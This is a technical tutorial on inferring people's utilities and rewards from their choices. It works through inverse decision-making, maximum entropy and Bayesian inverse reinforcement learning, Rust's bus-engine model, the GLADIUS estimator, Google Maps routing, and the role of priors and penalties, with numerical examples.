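He also needs to know those probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell assume that he does, but acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. If the doctor's p is always 0.05 higher than his, his estimate of her threshold will be 0.05 too low. If her true threshold is 0.2, he will estimate 0.15 and conclude that L is nearly 6 times c, when it is actually 4 times c.

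One of the paper's more useful results concerns doctors who do not use all the information they have. Suppose an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The probability of a heart attack might be 0.6 given the patient's full records, but 0.1 given those two measurements alone. If the doctor waits, an analyst who used 0.6 would conclude that she hardly minds missing a heart attack.

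If the analyst knows which measurements the decision-maker uses, he can calculate the probability from those alone, and the same theorem applies. If he doesn't know, he may still be able to recover her exact threshold, but he needs an extra technical condition and many more decisions, with the number growing as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. If he assumes only that her decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data won't determine the threshold, so he has to know something about how they fall short.

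Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the method to check for unfairness. An analyst could estimate a doctor's threshold separately for patients with and without insurance. If the thresholds differ, the doctor is weighing the same mistakes differently for the two groups. In practice, I would also require the probabilities to be equally accurate for both groups. Otherwise, a difference in record-keeping will look like discrimination.

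### The options someone turned down

The doctor had only two options, so the analyst knew from her choice exactly what she had rejected. When there are more options, the rejected ones become an important part of the evidence. Ordinary people seem to understand this well. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If no other box has an aubergine sandwich, she may be fond of aubergine, but if no other box has a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

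Jern and colleagues proposed that people make such inferences by running a decision model backwards. In their model, the utility of a box is the sum of the utilities of the things in it, and choices follow the logit rule. An observer starts with a prior over the chooser's utilities u and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(u | choice) = P(choice | u) × P(u) / P(choice)

In one of their worked examples, the boxes are bags of sweets. Each type of sweet is worth 1 to the chooser with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so sweet X has an expected utility of 1.40 before anyone sees a choice. Afterwards it is as follows:

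| What she chose | What she turned down | Expected utility of X |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, or B | 1.56 |

When both bags contain X, it cancels out, and the observer learns nothing about how much the chooser likes it. Similarly, if every drug a doctor could prescribe causes nausea, her choice of drug doesn't reveal how much she minds nausea. Someone who takes a bag with A and X over a bag with B may have wanted A, or just more sweets. Choosing X by itself is better evidence of liking X, and turning down two alternatives is better evidence than turning down one.

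This last comparison shows why the denominator in Bayes' rule matters. If X is her favourite, she picks it 59 percent of the time when there is one alternative and 42 percent of the time when there are two. A chooser about whom the observer knows nothing picks X half the time with one alternative and a third of the time with two. Being her favourite therefore raises the probability by a factor of about 1.18 with one alternative and 1.26 with two. The choice with two alternatives is stronger evidence that X is her favourite, though an observer who compared only the 59 and 42 percent figures would conclude the opposite.

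To test the model, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice that someone had made. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser could tolerate shock X.

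For sweets, the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the students' average ordering was 0.98. The top card in both orderings showed someone taking a single X over a bag of four other sweets. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90, or 0.93 if the model ranked choices by the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. The students also agreed with each other less about shocks. Ranking choices only by how probable they were if X was the favourite gave correlations of −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks. Ranking them only by how surprising they were gave 0.74 and 0.59, still below the full model.

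The students departed from the model in one respect. The model treats a choice with only one option the same as a choice in which every option contains X, since neither gives any information about X. The students ranked the cards with only one option lower, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had made a choice.

People may reach these judgements by simpler means, such as counting how many sweets the chooser gave up. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp compared their model with rivals built from ten such features and concluded that the data supported inverse decision-making. They note that both accounts could be right, because the features might describe how the mind carries out the calculation. This paper seems to report the same rankings as the later one, so it shouldn't count as a separate replication.

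The 2017 paper has two further experiments, in which participants judged which of two choices was better evidence of a preference. The model predicted the results of one, including a finding that earlier theories could not explain. In the other, participants did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly, which fits the noise in the logit rule. All of these experiments measured how people interpret choices. They could not test whether those interpretations were correct, because the choosers on the cards were hypothetical.

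## Estimating utilities from sequences of decisions

A bus company has ten identical buses with worn engines and plans to sell them all in two months. At the start of each month, the manager can replace a bus's engine or run the bus as it is, which means a month of extra repairs. He replaces six engines in the first month and one of the remaining four in the second.

An analyst who applied the logit rule to each month separately would get contradictory answers. With a noise scale of 1, the first month's choices imply that replacing an engine is better by log(6/4), or 0.41, than running it worn. The second month's choices imply that replacing it is worse by log(3/1), or 1.10. The manager's choices could differ even if his preferences stayed the same, because a new engine saves two months of repairs if he fits it in the first month but only one if he fits it in the second.

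In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action includes the value of what it leads to later. The analyst can't calculate this without knowing the manager's utilities, which are what the analyst wants to estimate. The economist John Rust studied a fuller version of this engine problem in 1987, and researchers still test new methods on it.

### The soft Bellman equation

The engine problem is a Markov decision process. Its states are the month and the condition of the engine, its actions are to replace the engine or keep it, and its rewards are the costs of engines and repairs, with a minus sign. Write Q(s, a) for the total value of taking action a in state s:

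Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An ideal manager always takes the action with the highest Q, so V(s) is that highest Q. He would also treat identical buses identically, which this manager does not. The usual remedy is to apply the logit rule to Q, so that the probability P(a | s) of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and to replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth version of it:

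V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Substituting the formula for Q into this gives the soft Bellman equation, which becomes the ordinary Bellman equation as σ falls to zero. When σ is positive and there is more than one action, V is higher than the best Q. For example, two actions that are each worth 10 give a V of 10 + 0.69σ.

Suppose a new engine costs 2, a month of repairs costs 1, σ is 1 and there is no discounting. In the second month, keeping a worn engine is worth −1 and replacing it is worth −2, so V is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or −0.69. In the first month, keeping it is therefore worth −1 − 0.69 = −1.69, and replacing it is worth −2, with nothing more to pay later. By the logit rule, the manager replaces 42 percent of the engines in the first month and 27 percent of the remaining ones in the second, although repairs and new engines cost the same in both months.

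If there is no last month to start from, a computer can start with a guess for V, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the error by β or less. When β is 0.95, it can take about 45 rounds to gain one decimal place of accuracy.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Now suppose the analyst does not know the costs. He assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are things he can count. Here the features are new engines and worn months, in which a bus runs on a worn engine. Across the ten buses, the manager fitted seven new engines and had seven worn months, an average of 0.7 of each per bus.

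Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it makes sense to match these totals. If the reward is linear in the features, then any policy with the same expected totals earns the same expected reward as the manager's policy, whatever his true weights are. But many policies can match the same totals. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, picks the one with the highest causal entropy:

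H = expected value of −Σ βᵗ log P(aₜ | sₜ)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are, so this policy assumes as little as possible beyond the totals. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in what the manager does, given the state he is in, while the entropy of the whole sequence also counts the randomness in what happens to him. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the entropy of the whole sequence would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, such as using an unreliable garage.

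The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each total that the policy has to match. The multipliers then play the part of reward weights. In a single state, the task becomes to choose the probabilities that maximise

Σ P(a) Q(a) − σ Σ P(a) log P(a)

Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, makes log P(a) equal to Q(a)/σ plus a constant. This is the logit rule, and substituting it into the formula gives a maximum of σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ), which is the soft V.

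The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and repeats four steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for V and Q.
2. Use the logit rule to get the probability of each action.
3. Compute the expected feature totals under those probabilities.
4. Add to each weight a step size times the person's total minus the model's total.

In the bus example, the starting weights are −2 for a new engine and −1 for a worn month. The example above covers the first two steps. In the third, the model predicts that 42 percent of engines are replaced in the first month and 27 percent of the remaining 58 percent in the second, for a total of 0.58 new engines per bus. It also predicts 0.58 worn months per bus in the first month and 0.42 in the second, for a total of 1.00.

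Both of the manager's totals were 0.7, so with a step size of 1, the weight on a new engine rises by 0.7 − 0.58 = 0.12 and the weight on a worn month falls by 0.3.

| | Weight on a new engine | Weight on a worn month | Engines per bus | Worn months per bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| After one update | −1.88 | −1.30 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| At convergence | −2.89 | −1.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

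After one update, both totals are close to the manager's, but the weights are still far from their best estimates, and the weight on a new engine has moved in the wrong direction. An analyst who stopped here would conclude that a new engine is as bad as 1.4 worn months, when the best estimate is 1.6.

Rawat and Rust show that the gap between the totals is also the gradient of the log-likelihood. The weights that match the manager's totals therefore make his decisions most probable.

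### Rust's model

Rust's manager always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for everything the analyst can't see, such as a free bay in the workshop. This is McFadden's model of a single choice, except that the manager also knows he will face new ε's every month and plans accordingly. Rust assumed that the ε's follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, and that once the state is known, this month's ε's don't help predict next month's.

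The soft Bellman equation follows from the same race as the logit rule. Each option's time now has rate exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and the winning time's rate is the sum of these. When we convert the winning time back into a value, the best option is worth σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) plus a Gumbel term with mean zero. Before he sees the ε's, the manager therefore expects a value equal to the soft V.

Maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's dynamic discrete choice model thus predict the same choices, but the entropy term means something different in each. In Rust's model, when the manager chooses an action, its ε is −σ log P(a | s) on average. If he chooses an action only 10 percent of the time in a given state, his unseen reasons are worth 2.3σ on average when he does choose it. Averaging over all his actions gives σ times the entropy. Gleave and Toyer instead use the term to model suboptimal actions as random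 mistakes.

The two interpretations can disagree about how well off the manager is. Suppose a second garage opens that is just like the first. If replacing an engine was his only option, V rises by 0.69σ. In Rust's model this is a real gain, because each garage will sometimes be the more convenient one. If his choice between them is noise, he gains nothing.

Rust's assumption that the ε's are new every month is strong. It fails if, for example, a bus has a hidden fault that lasts all year, because the manager then has the same unseen reason to replace its engine every month. Rawat and Rust say that researchers make this assumption, like the Gumbel one, mainly to keep the computation manageable.

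### Comparing the estimators

The main methods differ in how often they solve the decision problem and in whether they need the transition probabilities.

| Method | Solving the decision problem | Transition probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | For every trial set of weights | Needed | One set of weights |
| Conditional choice probabilities | Replaced by linear equations, often solved once | Needed | One set of weights |
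| Bayesian IRL | For every reward function it samples | Needed | A distribution over reward functions |
| Adversarial methods | By training a policy alongside | Not needed, but the policy has to act | A policy, sometimes with a reward function |
| GLADIUS | By training Q on recorded transitions | Not needed | Q and a reward function |

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm starts with some weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, computes the likelihood of the observed choices, and adjusts the weights to increase that likelihood, repeating these steps as needed. The usual solver for the Bellman equation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. This is manageable if the state is one of 20 levels of mileage, but ten variables with 20 levels each give about 10 trillion states, which is too many for this solver.

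Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability method, from 1993, uses the observed frequencies to avoid these repeated solutions. The ten buses are enough to show how. In the second month, the manager replaced a quarter of the worn engines. The logit rule implies that V equals Q for replacing minus log(1/4), so V is the weight on a new engine plus 1.39. In the first month, the log odds of replacing were 0.41, which must equal

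(weight on a new engine) − (weight on a worn month) − V

The weight on a new engine cancels, leaving a weight on a worn month of −1.79. From the second month's log odds, the weight on a new engine is 1.10 lower than that, or −2.89. The repeated updates converged to these same weights.

In larger problems, the choice frequencies are unreliable in states that few people reach, and the errors spread to the estimated weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced these errors by using the estimated weights to compute better choice probabilities, then estimating the weights again. Rawat and Rust report that if the process converges, it gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested method, usually in less time.

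Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior over reward functions and samples from the posterior. Each sampling step tries a small change to the rewards, solves the decision problem again, and accepts or rejects the change based on the prior and the fit to the observed choices. The prior can act as a penalty on utilities. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single set of weights does not. However, Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote that researchers had demonstrated the method only in relatively simple environments.

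Bayesian IRL also applies the logit rule to the ordinary Q instead of the soft one, so it models people who don't anticipate the noise in their own later choices. If both weights are zero, for example, it predicts that the manager will replace half the engines in the first month, because both actions are worth 0. The soft model predicts a third, because it gives equal probability to replacing in the first month, replacing in the second, and never replacing. Rawat and Rust call the first result label bias, because it favours histories with fewer branches. But it would be the right prediction for a manager who makes mistakes and doesn't expect to.

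Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. In Ho and Ermon (2016), one network learns to distinguish the person's actions from the model's, while the other learns a policy that makes them hard to distinguish. This requires a simulator, or a real environment in which the policy can safely make mistakes. The policy may imitate the person very well, but the first network's output is not a reward function that an analyst can use elsewhere. Fu and colleagues (2018) added a structure that separates out the reward. Their guarantee applies only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. The bus company doesn't meet the second condition, because replacing an engine costs money and its reward therefore also depends on its action.

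### Penalties on Bellman error

When there are too many states to solve the problem exactly, the analyst can approximate the value function with a flexible formula or a neural network. But an approximation fitted only to the observed choices may not be the value function of any reward function the analyst is considering. Penalising mismatch between the approximation and the rewards can keep them consistent.

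Luo and Sang (2022), in *Penalized Sieve Estimation of Structural Models*, approximate a model's solution with a sum of simple functions, and penalise it for violating the model's equilibrium conditions. They applied this to Walmart and Kmart's decisions about which markets to enter. For a single decision-maker, according to Rawat and Rust, who call the estimator SEES, it maximises

log-likelihood − λ × average squared Bellman error

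The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Penalising it does not favour small or simple utilities, even though λ looks like a regularisation constant on them, because every reward function has a value function that satisfies the equation exactly. The penalty can therefore be zero both for a manager who hates repairs and for one who barely minds them. Raising λ makes the value function fit whatever weights the analyst is considering, without pulling those weights towards zero. The penalty can still count against some rewards by accident if the approximation is too crude to represent their value functions.

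GLADIUS is a method of this kind that avoids estimating transition probabilities. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, assume that the analyst knows the reward for one action in every state, which they call the anchor action. They minimise the sum of Q's error in predicting the choices and its squared Bellman error at the anchor actions. The choices determine only the differences between the Q values in a state, so the anchor is needed to fix their level.

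The Bellman equation averages over possible next states, but each record shows only one. Suppose the next state is worth −10 or −14 with equal probability, and β is 0.95. The correct Q uses the average, −12. Each record is therefore off by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, which adds 3.61 to the squared error even though Q is correct. More data does not remove this error, and minimising it would distort Q by making the values of the next states more alike.

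GLADIUS uses a second network, ζ, to estimate the average value of the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the training as two alternating steps. The first fits ζ to the values of the next states in the data. The second improves Q, using ζ to subtract the unwanted 3.61. At the end, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β ζ(s, a)

Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and the other, in the case they highlight, shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training steps. Halving the first part therefore takes four times as much data, and halving the second takes 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and that the training meets some technical conditions.

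GLADIUS was tested on simulated buses with 20 levels of mileage, where maintenance costs 1 per level and a new engine costs 5. With 1,000 buses, each observed for 100 periods, the average error in the rewards was 0.52 percent. Fitting a network to the choices alone, with no Bellman term, gave an error of 72 percent, which is strong evidence that the term matters for recovering rewards.

The comparison with Rust's algorithm is less clear. Its error was 0.71 percent, slightly worse than that of GLADIUS, although it was given the true transition probabilities and the fact that costs rise linearly with mileage. Kang and colleagues explain that the score depends mostly on mileages 1 to 5, where the buses spend nearly all their time. Their sample has no case of a manager keeping an engine at mileage 10. The true reward for doing so is −10, which Rust's algorithm estimated as −10.12 and GLADIUS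 as −9.36. Rust's algorithm would therefore be better for predicting what would happen if the company ran its engines for longer, as long as costs did rise linearly.

GLADIUS has a clearer advantage when there are many variables. With 100 irrelevant variables added, far too many for Rust's algorithm to handle, GLADIUS had an error of about 11 percent. However, the simulated managers followed the assumed decision model exactly, and real managers may not.

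### Taxis and Google Maps

Road networks suit these methods because the map supplies the states and actions, and each turn leads to a known road. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied an early version of maximum entropy IRL to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It maximised the entropy of whole routes, which is equivalent to using causal entropy when transitions are deterministic. Rawat and Rust report that the method predicted nearly 80 percent of paths in a held-out sample.

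The meaning of such a percentage depends on how the researchers score a prediction. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports two measures. In a group of test cities, the best model predicted 50 percent of car journeys exactly, and the predicted and actual routes overlapped by 71 percent on average.

The Google researchers had to estimate 360 million parameters on a road network with 200 million states. To make this feasible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. They also used the soft model, in which drivers choose noisily, for only a set number of steps. After that, they assumed that drivers follow the best route, which ordinary route-finding software can compute efficiently.

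Google's researchers learned rewards instead of a policy because a policy needs separate instructions at every junction for every destination, while one reward per road segment works for all destinations. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and use them to find the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

The reported improvement of 16 to 24 percent is relative. For cars worldwide, the share of routes predicted exactly rose to about 50 percent, from about 43 percent with a hand-designed combination of travel time and penalties. For two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in the smaller group of cities, the share rose from about 45 to 56 percent.

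The choice of estimator made little difference. In the test cities, maximum entropy IRL, Bayesian IRL and the new algorithm each predicted about 50 percent of car routes exactly with the most flexible reward function and about 45 percent with a simple linear one. An analyst with this much data might gain more from describing the roads better than from refining the theory of how drivers choose.

These scores measure agreement with the routes people took, which may not be the routes they would have liked best. People were also using Google's navigation during these trips, so some may have taken a road to follow its directions.

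## Choosing a penalty on the utilities

The bus company's manager replaced six engines in the first month and one in the second, and from these choices maximum likelihood estimates the utility of a new engine at −2.89. Without the one replacement in the second month, there would be no finite estimate, because the model would fit his choices better and better as the estimated utilities of a new engine and of a month with a worn engine fell together without limit.

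Analysts can steady such an estimate by maximising

average log-likelihood − penalty on the utilities

where the average here is per bus. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the manager's actual record gives −0.53 for a new engine and −0.60 for a worn month. The record with no replacements in the second month gives −0.89 and −0.63. One decision now makes only a modest difference, but the penalty has also pulled both weights a long way from −2.89 and −1.79, the values that fit the actual record best.

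The other use of a penalty is to choose between utility functions that fit the observed decisions equally well, since recording more decisions cannot settle the choice. Ng and Russell used a penalty this way in 2000.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with a complete policy that the analyst takes to be optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method. The reward depends only on the state, and the person takes action a* in every state (the analyst can relabel the actions to make this true). Write r for the list of rewards, V for the list of values and P* for the table of transition probabilities under a*. Then

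V = r + βP*V, so V = (I − βP*)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Since the immediate reward is the same whatever the person does, a* is optimal if it leads to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action a leads to:

(P* − P_a)(I − βP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. Among the reward functions that satisfy all of these inequalities, including every constant one, Ng and Russell choose the one that maximises

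Σ (expected V after a* − expected V after the next best action) − λ Σ |r(s)|

where both sums run over the states. The first sum is the margin by which the person's actions beat the alternatives. Each reward has to lie between −r_max and r_max, because otherwise the analyst could often increase the margin forever by doubling the rewards. A computer can solve the whole problem by linear programming.

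A small example shows what λ does. A man is in a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C. At each step he can go left or right, and if there is no room in that direction he stays where he is. He always goes right. With β at 0.5, the values of the rooms are

V(C) = 2r(C)

V(B) = r(B) + r(C)

V(A) = r(A) + 0.5r(B) + 0.5r(C)

Going right beats going left by V(B) − V(A) in room A, by V(C) − V(A) in room B and by V(C) − V(B) in room C. These add up to 3r(C) − r(B) − 2r(A). If r_max is 1, the best rewards are as follows:

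| λ | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell's grid worlds gave similar results. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows one of their true reward functions, with a reward in only one state, and reports that the estimated rewards became simpler as λ increased. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, describes a transition at a value λ₀. Above λ₀ every reward is zero, and below it the reward function stays well away from zero. Vaidyanath recommends a λ just below λ₀. In the corridor, λ₀ is 3, and a value just below it leaves a reward only in room C.

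Zhu and colleagues prove that such a point exists. If all rewards start at zero, each unit of reward adds λ to the penalty, so it is worth adding only if it increases the margin by more than λ. In the corridor, a unit of reward increases the margin most in room C, where it adds 3.

They also tested the method on their own 16 × 16 grid, with λ = 2. The true and estimated rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, on a scale where proportional rewards have a similarity of 1 and random rewards about 0. The best policy under the estimated rewards matched the original in 94 percent of states. The inequalities make the original policy optimal in every state, so the other 6 percent are presumably ties between equally good actions.

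When people pursue one goal after another, their choices may be so inconsistent that only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities. Any positive λ then reduces those rewards to zero. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the record where the goal changes and estimating the rewards for each part separately.

Ng and Russell also cover problems with too many states to list. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and check the inequalities in a sample of states. There may be no weighted sum that makes the person's policy optimal, so they allow violations but count them double, as Vaidyanath explains. When they have only a sample of the person's behaviour, they look for weights under which it earns more reward than a list of other policies, by as wide a margin as possible. They then find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and repeat.

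### What each penalty assumes about people

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of a utility function u, given the choices, is

log P(choices | u) + log P(u) + a constant

The first term is the log-likelihood. The second is the logarithm of the prior, and its negative is a penalty. Maximising fit minus a penalty therefore finds the most probable utility function under some prior.

A Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|u|/b), gives an absolute-value penalty of |u|/b. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ gives a squared penalty of u²/(2τ²). If the analyst averages the log-likelihood over n buses, he has to divide the penalty by n as well. With ten buses, the penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squares therefore amounts to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's record gives these estimates under different priors:

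| Prior for the weights | New engine | Worn month |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no penalty) | −2.89 | −1.79 |
| Laplace, centred on 0, with b = 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Normal, centred on 0, with τ = 1 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Normal, centred on other managers' averages of −2 and −1, with τ = 1 | −2.05 | −1.35 |

The absolute-value penalty suits people who care a lot about a few things and hardly at all about the rest. It often sets weights to exactly zero, as it does for the new engine here. This is more believable for rewards than for total utilities. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, notes that the reward function may be the sparser of the two. For instance, if only room C has a reward, rooms A and B are still valuable as ways of getting there. (Strictly, someone with a Laplace prior doesn't believe that any weight is exactly zero. The zeros appear because the analyst reports only the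 most probable weights.)

The squared penalty suits people who care a little about many things. It penalises one large weight more than several small ones, so it tends to spread the explanation across features.

A smoothness penalty builds in the assumption that people value similar outcomes similarly. Suppose we can infer from the manager's choices that maintenance costs 1 at mileage level 1, 2 at level 2 and so on up to 5 at level 5, but nothing about higher levels. Penalising the squared differences between costs at neighbouring levels gives an estimate of 5 at level 10, because the penalty is lowest if costs stop rising where the data end. Penalising changes in the slope instead continues the straight line and gives 10. Both estimates are smooth, but they would lead an analyst to give the company different advice on whether to run its engines for longer.

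In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir use a related prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. The prior makes states that differ in only one respect likely to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. They also suggest a prior that favours very low and very high rewards over middling ones, for tasks with a few clear goals.

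Shrinkage towards a population average assumes that this manager resembles other managers. Of the three penalties in the table, it gives the most plausible estimates, at least if the averages come from people doing the same job. But it will make an unusual manager look more ordinary than he is, so a researcher looking for unusual managers would need a longer record of each.

Penalties also depend on choices that don't affect behaviour. For example, adding 100 to every entry in the doctor's original table adds 400 to the sum of absolute utilities. Measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its weight a thousand times smaller, so the penalty on it almost disappears. The analyst has to decide what counts as zero and choose sensible units before penalising anything.

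The noise scale σ causes a similar difficulty, because choices determine the weights only as multiples of σ. An analyst who expects small weights therefore also expects the manager to choose erratically.

### Is the margin method a Laplace prior?

Ramachandran and Amir state that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The penalty fits this interpretation because λ times the sum of absolute rewards is the negative log of a Laplace prior, up to a constant. The margin must then serve as the log-likelihood, which is harder to justify.

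If the man in the corridor never makes mistakes, he goes right with probability 1 under every reward function that makes going right strictly better. They all have the same likelihood, however wide their margins are. If he follows the logit rule instead, the log-probability that he chooses the better of two actions, when it is better by m, is

−log(1 + exp(−m/σ))

This increases with m but levels off, whereas each extra unit of Ng and Russell's margin counts equally, however large the margin already is. The two nearly agree only if σ is much larger than m, which means he chooses almost at random. So the preference for wide margins is better understood as a second assumption about rewards than as evidence from his choices.

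*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi and Kim, extends the Bayesian interpretation to other methods. In their scheme, both maximum entropy IRL and Ng and Russell's version of IRL for sampled behaviour have a uniform prior.

Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters, using simulated agents on a grid of 576 squares. They drew the true weights from a normal distribution and estimated them from 500 recorded steps:

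| Unknown weights | Prior | Error in the weights | Value lost by following the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| 36 | Normal | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 576 | Uniform | 13.87 | 1.06 |
| 576 | Normal | 2.40 | 0.40 |

With 36 weights, the normal prior made the estimated weights much more accurate but did not improve the resulting policy. With 576 weights, it improved both. These results overstate the prior's benefit, because the true weights were drawn from that same distribution.

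The normal prior may also have reduced the errors mainly by keeping the weights small. Choi and Kim report a variance of 0.1. With that variance, guessing zero for all 576 weights would typically give an error of about 7.6. But if 0.1 was the standard deviation, guessing zero would give an error of 2.4, the same as the estimate's error.

Choi and Kim disagree with Ramachandran and Amir about which reward function to report. Ramachandran and Amir favour the posterior mean, and prove that the best policy for the mean reward function has the lowest expected loss. Choi and Kim reply with an example of five states in a row. Even with the prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the mean reward function differs from the observed policy in one state, while the most probable reward function gives the right policy.

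The example works only because the likelihood allows for mistakes. If the analyst were certain that the policy was optimal, the only reward functions left would be those under which it is optimal, and it would also be optimal under their average.

### Matching averages within a tolerance

An absolute-value penalty can also be understood without any prior. Without a penalty, maximum entropy IRL closes the gap between the person's average total for each feature and the model's. With σ at 1, that gap is the slope of the average log-likelihood, so a penalty of λ Σ |w_k| leaves three possibilities for each feature k:

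- If w_k is positive, the person's average is exactly λ above the model's.
- If w_k is negative, it is exactly λ below.
- If w_k is zero, the gap is anywhere from −λ to λ, since moving the weight in either direction would add at least as much to the penalty as to the fit.

The penalty therefore lets each average miss by up to λ. In fact, the analyst would get the same policy by looking for the one with the highest causal entropy H among those whose averages all come within λ of the person's. To see why, attach a multiplier to each limit. A feature has an upper and a lower limit, but the model can only be at one of them, so a single number w_k can represent both multipliers. The problem is then to maximise over policies, and minimise over w,

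H + Σ w_k (model's average − person's average) + λ Σ |w_k|

For a given w, the best policy is the soft policy with reward weights w. With this policy, the first two terms equal the negative average log-likelihood if nothing happens by chance, as in the bus example, and equal it on average otherwise. Minimising the whole expression over w is therefore the same as maximising the average log-likelihood minus λ Σ |w_k|.

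The Laplace prior in the bus table corresponds to a λ of 0.1, which allows the model's predicted averages to differ from the manager's by up to 0.1. The manager averaged 0.7 worn months per bus, and the model predicts 0.8, which is right at the limit. He also fitted 0.7 new engines per bus. The model predicts 0.76 even if new engines cost nothing, which is within the tolerance, so the estimated cost stays at zero. Some tolerance is reasonable with only ten buses, but an engine cost of zero is absurd.

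### From penalties to measures of imitation

Ho and Ermon proved a more general version of this result in the 2016 paper that introduced their adversarial method. Let d(s, a) be how much more often the person takes action a in state s than the model does, counting later steps for less because of discounting. Suppose the analyst estimates a reward function with a penalty ψ(r) and then trains a policy on it. The resulting policy minimises

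ψ*(d) − H

where ψ*(d) is the largest value that Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r) can take for any reward function r. The sum is how much better the person does than the model if r is the true reward function. So ψ* measures how far the model is from the person by looking for the reward function that makes the model look worst, after subtracting the penalty on that function. The proof finds the policy and the reward function together, and relies on the fact that it makes no difference which of them the analyst optimises first.

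Some penalties give familiar measures of distance:

| Penalty on the reward function | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| None | Match the person's frequencies exactly |
| λ times the sum of absolute rewards | Keep every gap within λ |
| λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards | Keep the sum of squared gaps, divided by 2λ, low |
| None for rewards between −1 and 1, and no others allowed | Keep the sum of absolute gaps low |

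With no penalty, the policy has to avoid any action that the person happened not to take, even if he would have taken it on another day. If any gap is nonzero, the analyst can give that action an arbitrarily large reward or punishment, which makes ψ* infinite.

The penalty Ho and Ermon chose for their own method depends on the person's data. It leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (apart from a constant), which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the person's actions from the model's, so their method trains a classifier. Parr describes its experimental results as impressive compared with earlier approaches, but warns that such networks are fiddly to train.

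An engineer who only wants to imitate a person's decisions well can therefore choose the penalty based on which mistakes matter, without assuming anything about the person's utilities, but this method doesn't work when the goal is to learn the utilities themselves.

### Simple utilities and true ones

The obvious objection is that people's utilities may not be simple. The man in the corridor might be going to room C because he likes it, or he might be getting away from smoke in room A. Rewards of −1 in A and 0 elsewhere also make going right optimal (in C, going left is equally good). These rewards are as simple as a single reward of 1 in C, and their absolute values have the same sum. Ng and Russell's method selects the reward in C only because its margin is 3 instead of 2, and that difference comes from the layout of the rooms.

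The difference matters in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli make this point about reward functions that explain the same behaviour. If each move took a little effort, the man would still walk from B to C if he liked C, but he would stay in B if he only wanted to avoid A.

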